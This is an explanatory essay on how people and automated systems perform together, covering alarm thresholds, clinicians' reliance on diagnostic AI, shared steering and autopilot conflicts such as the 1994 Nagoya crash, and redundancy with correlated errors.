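The machine also has a criterion. Its designer often chooses the one that gives the machine the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods analysed a different arrangement from the radiologist's, in which an automatic monitor tracks a process, such as a power plant or a flight, and the person looks closely only when it raises an alarm. They found that the pair's performance depends heavily on how well the machine's criterion fits the person's workload and way of monitoring.

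In an invented example, a machine monitors 1,000 pumps, 20 of which are faulty. With a strict criterion, it flags 10 of the faulty pumps and 3 sound ones, so it makes 13 errors. With a lenient criterion, it flags 18 faulty pumps and 70 sound ones, so it makes 72 errors. Its sensitivity (d′) is about 2.7 with either criterion. If the machine worked alone and both kinds of error were equally bad, the strict criterion would be close to the best possible.

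Now an operator checks every flagged pump. She recognises 90% of the faulty ones and dismisses 95% of the false alarms. With the strict setting, the pair makes about 11 errors, nearly all of them faults the machine didn't flag. With the lenient setting, the pair makes about 7 because she dismisses most of the false alarms, even though this setting was far worse for the machine alone.

This depends on the operator having time to check 88 alarms. If she can check only 22 and ignores the rest, the lenient setting leads to about 17 errors, more than the strict machine would have made without her. The strict setting produces only 13 alarms, so she can still check them all. A designer therefore can't choose the best setting without knowing how many alarms the operator can check.

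The same alerting threshold may not suit every user. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) had 47 people correct texts with a simulated spell-checker that highlighted suspect words. The better threshold depended on the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. On easier texts, a more sensitive spell-checker reduced the more able participants' errors by 30%.

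Such results would be hard to predict. As Gadala and colleagues explain, one could argue that new drivers need more collision warnings than experts because they miss more dangers, or that they need fewer because they may brake sharply at a false alarm. Designers can't simply let users choose either, because participants in the spelling experiment weren't significantly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them. The 30% figure may not carry over from spelling errors to collisions, but the experiment gives designers a reason to test alarms with the people who will use them.

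### What people do with good advice

Experimenters have compared real people with models of ideal users, which show what is possible. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, ran three experiments with 113 people in all. Participants saw images of blue and orange dots, on average 52% one colour and 48% the other, and had to say which colour was more common. In half of the main trials, they first saw the answer of a program that was right 93% of the time. They knew this figure, and they learned after every image whether they had been right.

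Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the program. They would have reached 93% by copying it. Bartlett and McCarley also calculated how well each pair would have done under seven rules for combining the two judgments:

| Rule | How the pair decides | Rule's d′ minus the participants' d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both members' evidence, with more weight on the better member's | +1.00 |
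| Equal weighting | Averages both members' evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Ideal contingent criterion | Shifts the person's criterion by the right amount after each answer | +0.69 |
| Either one | Answers "orange" if either member does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always follows the more sensitive member | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the program in 93% of disagreements, at random | +0.11 |
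| Coin flip | Settles disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

Participants clearly outperformed only the coin flip. In two of the experiments, the program also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. A pair that used this number fully could have followed one of the two weighting rules, but participants did no better with the number than without it. A points system in the third experiment made no detectable difference either.

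The participants' answers didn't fit in detail the pattern expected from people who follow the program in 93% of disagreements. Two explanations fit about equally well. People may have shifted their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, or each person may have deferred to the program at random, at their own rate anywhere from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley favour the insufficient shift, partly because people in other detection tasks also adjust their criteria too little when the odds change. One could test this by checking whether people override the program more often when their own evidence is strong, as the first explanation predicts and the second does not.

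*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found similar inefficiency when people screened simulated baggage, as did *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) when people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) found that people came close to ideal performance with a program that was barely better than chance, but fell far short of it with a highly reliable one. We would expect this if people shift their criteria too little, because almost worthless advice calls for almost no shift.

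These tasks may understate how well people perform at work, because participants judging pictures of random dots had no background knowledge that the program lacked. A doctor reading a scan, by contrast, may know that the patient had an operation last year that explains an odd shape.

### The eight reliance patterns

Andrea Campagner, Federico Cabitza and Vincenzo Crupi examined data from clinicians in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* In each of their seven studies, a clinician first gave a diagnosis alone, then saw a machine's answer, and then made a final decision. Each of these three judgments can be right or wrong, which gives eight *reliance patterns*. The last column shows how often each occurred when radiologists read MRI scans of knees:

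| Clinician at first | Machine | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 82 |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
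| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 947 |

The names are awkward. "Beneficial over-reliance", for instance, means that someone took good advice. But the counts are enough to apply the rescue-and-spoil equation. The radiologists made 202 + 1 = 203 rescues and 238 + 11 = 249 spoils, so out of 1,548 readings, the pair got 46 fewer right than the machine alone.

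Campagner and colleagues prove a condition for synergy for cases where the final decision never departs from an answer on which the clinician and the machine agree. When the two disagree, the clinician must be right in most of the cases where the final decision follows the clinician (*human correction*), and the machine must be right in most of the cases where the decision follows the machine (*algorithmic correction*). If the machine is the better member, human correction is enough on its own, because a team that beats the machine also beats the clinician.

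They also give a more general condition that allows for departures from a shared answer. In terms of the eight patterns, it means that the team gets more cases right than either the machine or the human. It is therefore true by arithmetic, like the rescue-and-spoil equation. Such conditions show where a gain or loss came from, but not how to train a radiologist to make more rescues.

*Appropriate reliance*, a common standard for using advice well, neither guarantees synergy nor is necessary for it. In one version, people must accept correct advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. Suppose a doctor is wrong and the machine is right in 200 cases, and she accepts its advice in 120 of them. In another 60 cases she is right and the machine is wrong, and she keeps her own answer in 40. She meets both requirements, but the pair does worse than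 the machine alone because she spoils 80 of its correct answers and rescues only 40 of its wrong ones. In one of the seven studies, on ulcerative colitis, clinicians failed the first requirement, but the pair still beat both of its members. Clinicians who were wrong at first rejected the machine's correct advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times.

The seven studies divide neatly according to who was better alone:

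| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Pair | Rescues | Spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
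| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

The pair did worse than the machine alone in all four tasks where the machine was better than the clinicians, but did better than either alone in the three tasks where the clinicians were better.

### Is there a dominance trap?

Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a *dominance trap*. On their account, clinicians come to rely too much on a strong machine and stop correcting it, so the pair makes errors that the clinician would have avoided alone.

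Their own counts suggest that the clinicians did not rely too much on the machine, since they rarely gave up a correct diagnosis for its wrong one. In the four studies where the pairs failed, clinicians who were right at first kept their diagnosis in 85% to 91% of the cases where the machine was wrong. In the ulcerative colitis and colorectal studies, where the pairs succeeded, they did so in only 78% and 64%.

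The losses came mainly from clinicians rejecting correct advice. In the four failures, clinicians who were wrong at first switched to the machine's correct answer in only 16% to 41% of cases. The radiologists reading knee scans kept a wrong diagnosis against correct advice 238 times, and gave up a correct one for wrong advice 21 times. They seem to have trusted the machine too little, like the people looking at coloured dots.

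This reluctance to change a first answer may also explain why teams tended to fail when the machine was the stronger member. Sticking to a first answer does little harm when the person is better than the machine, but when the machine is better, it makes the pair do worse than the machine would alone.

This doesn't rule out a dominance trap in everyday work. In all seven studies, clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the machine's, which probably encourages people to stand by their own view. In five, the machine was a simulation that the clinicians would not have used before. A doctor who has seen a good program's answer first, every day for years, may well stop looking for its mistakes. Testing this would require following doctors over time, or varying the machine's accuracy while keeping the doctors and cases the same.

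### Doctors, patients and language models

A scan-reading program receives the scan no matter what the radiologist does, but a language model usually receives only what its user types. The user can therefore affect the quality of the advice as well as how it is used.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial from late 2023 in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the others had only the usual sources. Graders scored the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each, and their proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

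Goh and colleagues also tested the model alone, and it scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors working without it. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. Yet giving doctors the model barely improved their work.

The main objection to this kind of comparison is that the model alone has an unrealistically easy job. Researchers give it a complete, orderly description of the case and carefully written instructions. A patient at home has to work out which symptoms matter, and a doctor has to find them by asking questions and ordering tests. On this view, the trials measure how well people pass on information, or how well the researchers wrote up the cases, and show little about whether people use advice well.

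One can separate the two kinds of loss. Let M₁ be the model's accuracy with the complete case, and M₂ its accuracy with only what the user told it. Then

T − M₁ = (T − M₂) + (M₂ − M₁)

The last term is the information that never reached the model. The term before it is rescues minus spoils, measured relative to the advice the user actually received.

An experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public consulted a model about medical scenarios, allows a rough version of this calculation. The objection can account for the 22 to 29 percentage points lost because the models had to get the facts from the participants. But at least another 31 points were lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. That figure probably overstates the participants' share of the blame, because the models tended to mention several conditions without making clear which was right, and picking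 the wrong one from a list is not quite the same as overriding the model.

The objection has less force against the trial by Goh and colleagues, because the doctors had the complete cases in writing and could have given them to the model. It has even less force against the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, in which every physician saw the model's answer to the same question. If those physicians changed their answers only to follow the model, they rejected its correct advice 61 times and its wrong advice 25 times. That left them with 36 fewer correct answers than the model, even though no information was lost before it reached the model.

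Testing a model on complete cases can still overstate its ability. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor usually has to make such a list before ordering the tests that determine the diagnosis. A fairer test of the machine alone would have the model question the patient and decide which tests to order, without anyone writing up the case for it.

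## When human and machine steer at the same time

When a machine only gives advice, the person makes the final decision and can take time over it. But in many vehicles, the person and the machine both move the controls, often several times a second. Some cars turn the steering wheel while the driver is holding it, and an aircraft's computers move the same surfaces on its wings and tail as the pilot does. A machine that steers also changes what the driver has to deal with next, whereas a program that reads a scan leaves the scan unchanged.

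Two good controllers steering at the same time can interfere with each other even if both have correct information. They may correct the same error twice, work towards different targets, or blend two safe plans into an unsafe one.

### Correcting the same error twice

A controller, whether a person or a device, uses *feedback* when it measures how far something is from its target and acts to reduce this error. Its *gain* is how strongly it responds to an error of a given size, and its *delay* is how long it takes to start responding.

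Suppose a gust leaves an aircraft's nose 1 degree too high. A controller with a gain of 3 per second lowers the nose at 3 degrees per second for each degree of error, after a delay of 0.3 seconds. Nothing happens for the first 0.3 seconds. For the next 0.3 seconds, the controller is still responding to the original 1-degree error, so it lowers the nose by 0.9 degrees. Because the correction always lags behind the error, the nose then overshoots to about 0.4 degrees too low, but the swings soon die out.

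If a second, identical controller is added and neither allows for the other, together they lower the nose at 6 degrees per second. In the same 0.3 seconds the nose drops 1.8 degrees and overshoots to 1.3 degrees too low, which is a larger error than the gust caused. The next swing is larger still, and before long each cycle lasts about 1.2 seconds and is about 45% bigger than the one before, even though either controller alone would have levelled the nose.

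Engineers write this kind of loop as

L(s) = K e^(−sT) / s

where K is the gain and T the delay. The variable s lets them work out how the loop responds to slow and fast swings. Dividing by s means that the controller's effects add up over time, and e^(−sT) represents the delay. The loop is stable only if KT is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Each controller alone has a KT of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. When both act, the gains add up and KT is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, which is over the limit.

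When the nose swings steadily up and down, the controller's correction takes effect a quarter of a cycle late, because the controller sets how fast the nose turns, not where it points. If the nose swings at π/(2T) radians per second, the delay adds another quarter of a cycle, so the correction for one swing arrives half a cycle late and strengthens the next. At that rate, the correction is 2KT/π times as large as the swing that prompted it. Swings die out if this ratio is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, so the limit is KT = π/2.

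The example depends on both controllers being slow. If the second one had the same gain but responded almost instantly, the pair would be stable however long the first one's delay was, because the quick corrections would damp the swings that the slow ones cause. Many aircraft have such a device, called a *stability augmentation system*, and it normally makes the pilot's job easier. The danger in adding a machine to a loop that a person already controls therefore comes from adding more strong corrections based on old information, not from the addition itself.

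### Can't the pilot ease off?

One reply is that people can adjust their gain. A pilot who notices that the aircraft is overreacting can make smaller movements, and if each of the two controllers responded half as strongly, KT would fall back to 0.9.

Good theory supports this reply. The engineer Duane McRuer proposed a *crossover model* of how people steer to cancel an error they can see. Jackson explains in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model* that it treats the person and the vehicle together as a gain, an integration (the adding up of effects over time) and a pure delay, which is the same form as L(s). This one form can describe many vehicles because people change how they steer to suit each one. On this view, a machine that joins in is just another change in the vehicle, and the person will adapt to it.

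The best evidence on the limits of this adaptation comes from *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which a pilot's corrections sustain the swings they are meant to stop. According to *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, most pilots have had a mild case, often while getting used to an aircraft. Its chapter *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* mentions 15 oscillations during tests of a Swedish fighter, the Saab J-35, in 1960, seven of them with pilots flying it for the first time. The usual cure is to let go of the stick until the aircraft settles, and then to practise. This all fits with people adapting.

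Severe oscillations are different, partly because they develop quickly. In January 1960, a T-38 training jet began to oscillate gently without any pilot input, because of a fault in how the aircraft and its stability augmentation system interacted. The pilot switched off the part of the system that controlled pitch (the up-and-down angle of the nose) and tried to steady the aircraft himself. The aircraft began to swing 1.2 times a second. Within about one cycle, the forces reached 5 times the force of gravity in each direction, and they then rose to 8 times, close to the aircraft's design limit. The swings ended when he stopped trying to control them.

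The automatic system was already off by then, so the violent part of this event wasn't caused by two controllers working against each other. But it shows how little time a pilot may have to adapt after the machine's contribution suddenly changes. At 1.2 cycles a second, a complete swing takes about 0.8 seconds.

Sometimes a pilot can't ease off because the task requires precision. The National Research Council describes tests of an F-14, a US Navy fighter, with a backup control system that moved its tail surfaces at only 10 degrees per second instead of 35. To find out whether it could still refuel in the air, the testers approached a tanker in small steps. The aircraft handled well until it was about 5 feet from the basket at the end of the tanker's fuel hose. As soon as its probe made contact, the aircraft began to oscillate so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked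 at 90 degrees, before the probe came free.

Something similar happened on a later flight, which helped to explain why. The pilot had been keeping his position relative to the tanker's body. In the last 2 or 3 feet he began to aim at the basket itself, which required accuracy to within inches instead of feet, and his fore-and-aft stick movements became three times as large.

Larger movements raise the gain, and when the tail surfaces are slow, they also raise the delay. At 10 degrees per second, a surface takes 0.2 seconds to move through 2 degrees and a full second to move through 10. An aircraft can therefore respond promptly to small corrections but very late to large ones, and K and T both rise when large corrections are needed. This is why the gradual approach gave the testers no warning.

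An automatic system that moves the same control surface as the pilot can create the same problem. It may already be moving the surface as far or as fast as it can go, so when the pilot commands more movement, the surface responds less than expected. With some older hydraulic controls, the stick became harder to move when the surface couldn't keep up. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, where the pilot's commands travel as electrical signals, the stick gives no such sign.

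The National Research Council concluded that most severe events came from faults in aircraft design, and preferred the term "aircraft-pilot coupling" because "pilot-induced" seemed to blame the pilot. *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior*, a survey in NASA's archive, likewise attributes these oscillations to the aircraft's response, the pilot's behavior and a triggering event.

Such events are rare because most flying doesn't involve tight, continuous corrections, so the reply that people adapt is usually right. It is weakest when the vehicle has just started to respond differently and the person can't safely let go of the controls. An automatic system that changes mode close to the ground can cause this.

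### Two targets and no resting point

A pair can also fail without oscillating if its members have different targets and neither gives way. Suppose a room has a heater set to 23 °C and a cooler set to 19 °C. Every minute, the heater raises its power by 100 watts for each degree that the room is too cold, and the cooler does the same for each degree that the room is too warm. This is called *integral control* because the response accumulates for as long as an error remains. It normally helps by removing small errors that a fixed response would leave.

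If r₁ and r₂ are the two targets, x is the temperature and k is the rate at which each device responds, then

- heating power changes at the rate k(r₁ − x)
- cooling power changes at the rate k(x − r₂)

Both powers stop changing only if x equals both r₁ and r₂, which is impossible when the targets differ. The room settles near 21 °C, so the thermometer shows no sign of a problem, but each device still measures an error of 2 degrees and therefore adds 200 watts every minute.

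If the heater can produce 2,000 watts and the cooler 3,000, the heater reaches its limit after about ten minutes, and the cooler brings the room down towards 19 °C. If someone then unplugs the cooler, the heater is running at full power with nothing to oppose it. So the conflict is hard to see while the two devices are evenly matched, and stopping one suddenly can be worse than leaving both on.

### China Airlines flight 140

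On 26 April 1994, a pilot and an autopilot worked against each other during a landing at Nagoya, Japan. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs what happened from the aircraft's recorders.

The aircraft was an Airbus A300-600R, which has two controls for pitch on its tail. The pilot pushes or pulls the control wheel to move the *elevators*, hinged flaps at the back of the horizontal tail. The whole horizontal tail, or *stabiliser*, can also tilt. Pilots and autopilots tilt it to *trim* the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the wheel. The stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevators, and moving it one degree has a considerably larger effect than moving them one degree.

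| Local time | Event | Stabiliser (nose-up) | Elevators (nose-down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | The first officer triggers the go lever by accident | 5.3° | 0° to 1° |
| 20:14:18 | Someone engages both autopilots | 5.3° | 3.5° |
| 20:14:37 | The stabiliser reaches its nose-up position limit | 12.3° | 8.5° |
| 20:14:57 | An automatic system raises the thrust | 12.3° | 9.9° |

The first officer was flying the approach by hand, at night but in good visibility. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever. Pilots use the go lever to *go around*, or give up a landing and climb away. The thrust increased, the guidance system changed to go-around mode, and the aircraft levelled off above its proper descent path. The captain noticed the mistake and told him to disengage the mode.

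Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the two pilots engaged both autopilots. The investigators couldn't establish which pilot, but thought the crew may have wanted help returning to the descent path. The guidance system was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots began to command a climb. The crew probably pressed the landing mode button to change this, but the button doesn't work from go-around mode unless a pilot selects other modes first.

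Meanwhile the first officer kept pushing the wheel forward, as the captain told him to. In go-around mode, a pilot who pushed hard enough could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser and moved it to counter his push. He pushed further, and within 19 seconds the stabiliser had tilted from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up.

For a while the two surfaces nearly cancelled each other out. The aircraft flew level and then began to descend, partly because thrust was reduced, so pushing must have seemed to be working. The cockpit recorder picked up three sounds that were probably the first officer pressing a trim switch to ease the force on the wheel. That switch has no effect while an autopilot is engaged.

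At 20:14:49, at about 700 feet, the first officer disconnected the autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. Eight seconds later, the aircraft was flying so slowly and with its nose so high that an automatic system increased the thrust to prevent a stall. The engines hang below the wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further.

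The captain took over at 20:15:03 and pushed the wheel fully forward, apparently still unaware of the stabiliser's position. When the nose kept rising, he gave up the landing and applied full thrust. The aircraft climbed steeply until its nose pointed about 53 degrees above the horizon, then stalled and fell. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The conflict between the surfaces resembles the one between the heater and the cooler, with two differences. The stabiliser reached its limit first but still overcame the elevators because it was much more powerful. And when the first officer ended the conflict by disconnecting the autopilots, he regained control of the elevators, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had moved it.

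The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. The autopilots would probably have flown an ordinary go-around if the first officer had let go of the wheel. With the autopilots off, he would probably have returned to his descent path or gone around by hand. Nagoya is therefore an unusually clear case of interference, where one member's action spoils what the other would have done well alone.

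The coupling was not the only cause. The investigators listed twelve, including poor coordination between the pilots, the captain's delay in taking over, and the crew's weak understanding of the autopilot. But the design made these mistakes easier to make and harder to notice. A gauge and two turning wheels beside the pilots' seats showed how the stabiliser was moving, but the pilots had little reason to look at them, and the cockpit was dark. No alarm warned them that they and the autopilot were giving opposite commands.

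Airbus had originally designed a sound to warn pilots whenever the stabiliser moved for long, including when an autopilot was moving it. The British regulator complained that the warning sounded too often during one stage of automatic landings, so Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command. This removed one of the few signals that might have alerted the crew at Nagoya.

Airbus also had reason to expect this kind of conflict, because similar incidents had occurred in 1985, 1989 and 1991. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the 1985 incident. An autopilot was holding an A300 at a selected altitude while the crew pushed the nose down, and the stabiliser moved to its nose-up limit. The nose rose to 24 degrees before the autopilot changed mode and began to trim the other way, which allowed the crew to recover. According to the FAA, the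 design was based on the assumption that crews wouldn't push or pull on the wheel for long while the autopilot was engaged.

In most modes, the autopilot on the Nagoya aircraft disconnected if a pilot pushed the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. In June 1993, Airbus recommended a modification that extended this rule to go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines decided to install it when the aircraft's flight control computers next needed repair, but none needed repair in the ten months before the crash. The investigators thought the modification would have prevented the accident. Even with it, a pilot who pushed against the autopilot below 400 feet could still drive the stabiliser the wrong way. The French, American, Japanese and Taiwanese authorities made the modification compulsory after the crash.

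### When a compromise is worse than either plan

Many designs that share control between a person and a machine combine the two sets of commands in software. Suppose a powered wheelchair is heading for a post, and the user steers 20 degrees to the left while the machine steers 20 degrees to the right. Either command alone would miss the post, but if the chair averages them, it drives straight into it.

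Trautman calls this way of combining decisions *linear blending*. The team's command is

u_team = K_h u_h + K_R u_R, with K_h + K_R = 1

where u_h is the human's command, u_R is the machine's, and K_h and K_R are the weights they receive. If left is negative, the chair in the example steers at 20 − 40K_h degrees. Suppose it has to turn at least 10 degrees to either side to miss the post. It then does so only if one member has at least three quarters of the weight. With any more even split, two safe commands produce a crash.

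Averaging often does no harm, and it can help. If the user steers 15 degrees to the left to avoid the post and the machine steers 25, the average of 20 also avoids it. When two members make independent random errors of about the same size, their average is typically about 30% closer to the right value than either member alone. Averaging two safe actions is reliably safe only if every action between them is also safe. This is usually true when the two members differ slightly about how to carry out the same plan, but often not when they have chosen different plans.

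Trautman's standard for any remedy is the guarantee that a team never does worse than either member, which he calls a lower bound. He wants it to hold however complicated the surroundings are, however unreliable the person or the machine is, and even if the machine's model of the person is wrong. His own method, *interacting random trajectories*, treats the person's commands as evidence about where she wants to go, instead of as numbers to average. At every moment, it looks for the combination of paths that is most probable given all the data so far:

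(h, f_R, f)* = argmax p(h, f_R, f | z_h, z_R, z_f)

Here h is the path the person intends, f_R is the machine's path, and f stands for the paths of everyone and everything else nearby. The three z terms are the data about each, such as the person's joystick movements. "Argmax" means the combination of paths with the highest probability. The machine takes the next step along its own path in that combination, then repeats the calculation.

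A much simplified example shows how this method deals with the post. Suppose the user's joystick movements suggest a 60% chance that she wants to go left, 10% straight on and 30% right. From its sensors alone, the machine gives left a 45% chance of being the best path and right a 55% chance, and rules out going straight. If the two sources are independent, one can multiply their probabilities, which gives 0.27 for left, 0 for straight and 0.165 for right. The chair therefore goes left. It doesn't take the average of left and right, because neither source gives that path a high probability.

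Trautman illustrates the advantage with a thought experiment in which a robot shares control with a human operator and has to get through a crowd waiting for a lift. Without further information, the robot's best path is to the right. Then a bell rings. The operator understands that the lift is coming and people are about to move, which makes left the best path and right the worst. The joint method uses the operator's knowledge and goes left, while linear blending discards that knowledge.

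But the method can fall below its own lower bound if the machine is wrong and overconfident. Suppose left is the better path, but the machine still gives the right-hand path a 95% chance of being best and reads the operator's joystick as only 60% likely to mean left. Left scores 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and right scores 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the robot goes right, and the operator would have done better alone. To avoid this, the machine has to give roughly the right weight to the possibility that she knows something its sensors can't detect.

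Trautman reports proving that the method meets his standard "under a variety of circumstances", which is much less than the standard demands. He accepts that a more general result would require a way to measure the size of errors in situations unlike those the system has learned from. The 2017 paper offers theory and thought experiments, and doesn't test people who share control with a machine. It cites earlier work in which robots that modelled themselves and a crowd jointly were three times safer. That result supports modelling a robot together with the people around it, but is little evidence of how well the method would infer the intentions of a person holding the joystick.

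### Does switching control solve the problem?

Trautman also rejects replacing averaging with switching, which gives one member full control at a time. He points out that switching is a special case of linear blending in which the weights are always 0 or 1, and argues that it can't guarantee his lower bound either.

The formula alone doesn't show that switching fails, because the proof that blending can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one doesn't apply when the weight is always 0 or 1. Whoever has control, the wheelchair goes left or right and misses the post. A team can even meet the lower bound by switching to its better member and staying there, provided that member is better in every situation the team will face.

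Switching has other problems, though. If control passes back and forth every fraction of a second, the chair turns a little left, then a little right, and may still hit the post, because rapid switching in effect averages the two steering commands over time. To prevent this, a designer can require a stronger reason for changing course than for keeping to it, which engineers call *hysteresis*. Larwood and colleagues mention it as a remedy for machine outputs that flicker around a threshold, but warn that it isn't always available. Hysteresis may also make the chair slow to react when someone steps in front of it.

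Switching can also give control to the wrong member. In the crowd by the lift, a rule that gave control to the robot because it usually navigates better would send the robot to the right. Switching also requires clear rules about who yields to whom. A lack of such rules contributed to the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002.

Finally, the handover itself can be dangerous. The National Research Council lists manual takeovers, and autopilots that disconnect while the aircraft is out of trim, among the changes that can set off an oscillation. At Nagoya, the first officer had sole control of the elevators after he disconnected the autopilots, but the aircraft did not respond normally. A safer handover would have returned the stabiliser to a suitable position first, or at least warned him that it was near its limit.

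Nagoya also contradicts Trautman's statement that commercial autopilots use only switching control. The first officer and the autopilot both controlled pitch for half a minute. No software averaged their commands, but the forces from the elevators and the stabiliser still added up on the tail. A designer who looks only at the software may therefore think one member is in control when both are.

### Feeling the disagreement

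In a car whose motor turns the steering wheel, the driver can feel what the machine is doing. This is called *force feedback* or *haptic shared control*. A simple model treats the driver and the motor as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards its own preferred angle. If these angles are θ_h and θ_m, and the stiffness of each spring is k_h and k_m, the wheel comes to rest where the two pulls balance:

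θ = (k_h θ_h + k_m θ_m) / (k_h + k_m)

This is linear blending again, with the driver's share of the stiffness as her weight, so sharing a wheel can still produce a bad compromise. But the driver can now raise her weight by gripping the wheel more firmly, or lower it by relaxing.

Suppose the driver wants to turn the wheel 20 degrees left, the motor pulls it towards 20 degrees right, and both are equally stiff, at 0.1 newton metres per degree. The wheel stays straight, and each pulls against the other with 2 newton metres. If she stiffens her arms to three times the motor's stiffness, the wheel turns 10 degrees left and the opposing pull rises to 3 newton metres. So she can turn the wheel her way without pressing a button, and she can feel from the force that the motor is steering differently.

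This works only if the motor behaves like a spring, pulling with constant force while the disagreement stays the same size. If the motor accumulates error instead, its pull grows for as long as she resists, and the two are again like the heater and the cooler. Stiffening her arms also raises her gain, and if her corrections come late, this can cause the kind of oscillation that pilots experience.

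A person can also feel a force without knowing what is causing it. The first officer at Nagoya kept pushing against strong resistance, and he may have taken a long time to realise that the autopilots were engaged. The captain, whose instructions he was following, couldn't feel the resistance until he took the wheel. A few seconds later he asked, "What's the matter with this?" The autopilots were already off when he took over, and the force he felt came from the position of the stabiliser.

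The rule that disconnects the autopilot at 15 kilograms of force combines force feedback with switching. The pilot feels a small disagreement through the wheel, and a large one switches the autopilot off. The threshold should be high enough that an accidental knock doesn't disconnect the autopilot, but low enough to prevent a long struggle. Even a good threshold doesn't protect a pilot who pushes just below it for half a minute, unless the stabiliser also stops moving against him.

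An experiment that compares shared steering with whichever of the driver and the motor steers better alone should include some hazards that only the driver or only the motor can detect. The experimenter should record both how well the car stays on a safe path and how hard the driver and the motor pull against each other. Low opposing force doesn't always mean good teamwork, because a driver who lets the motor steer into a parked car produces none, while one who steers hard against the motor to avoid the car produces a lot.

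## Redundancy and shared errors

Two controllers on one steering wheel can interfere with each other because both affect the steering. In other jobs, only one of the two has to succeed. If a driver and a car's sensors are both monitoring the road for pedestrians, only one has to detect the child stepping off the kerb. This redundancy, where one member can catch the other's mistake or take over when it fails, is perhaps the simplest argument for keeping a person beside a good machine.

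The members of a redundant pair can be identical or work in different ways. If a factory has two identical electric pumps, the second can take over when a bearing wears out in the first, but a power cut stops both. A diesel pump would keep running. Woods noticed that a person who checks a machine's answer by solving the whole problem again is more like the second electric pump. A doctor who instead asks whether the machine's diagnosis fits what she knows of the patient's history may catch errors that repeating the same analysis would miss.

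### How often both miss

Suppose a machine misses 1% of hazards and a person misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the person also misses 10% of the hazards that the machine misses. Out of 10,000 hazards, the machine misses 100 and the person catches 90 of those, so only 10, or 0.1%, get past both. The person catches those 90 despite missing ten times as many hazards as the machine overall.

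This requires the person to catch 90% of the 100 hazards that the machine missed. Many of them are probably hard to see, so 90% may be too optimistic.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a conventional way of allowing for this. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, wanted to estimate how often plant staff would fail at several tasks in a row. Someone who has failed at one task is often more likely to fail at the next, for example because she has misunderstood the state of the plant. Swain and Guttmann treated this dependence as a continuum and marked five points on it. Let N be the chance of failing the second task if it had nothing to do with the first. Applied to the person and the machine, with N = 10%, the five levels give:

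| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the person misses what the machine missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 0.10% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 0.15% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 23% | 0.23% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 0.55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1.00% |

The formula for high dependence is the midpoint between N, the second task's failure probability if the first failure makes no difference, and 1, where the first failure makes the second certain. This is equivalent to assuming that half the time, whatever caused the first failure also causes the second, and the other half, the first failure has no effect on the second task. With high dependence, the person catches only 45 of the machine's 100 misses instead of 90.

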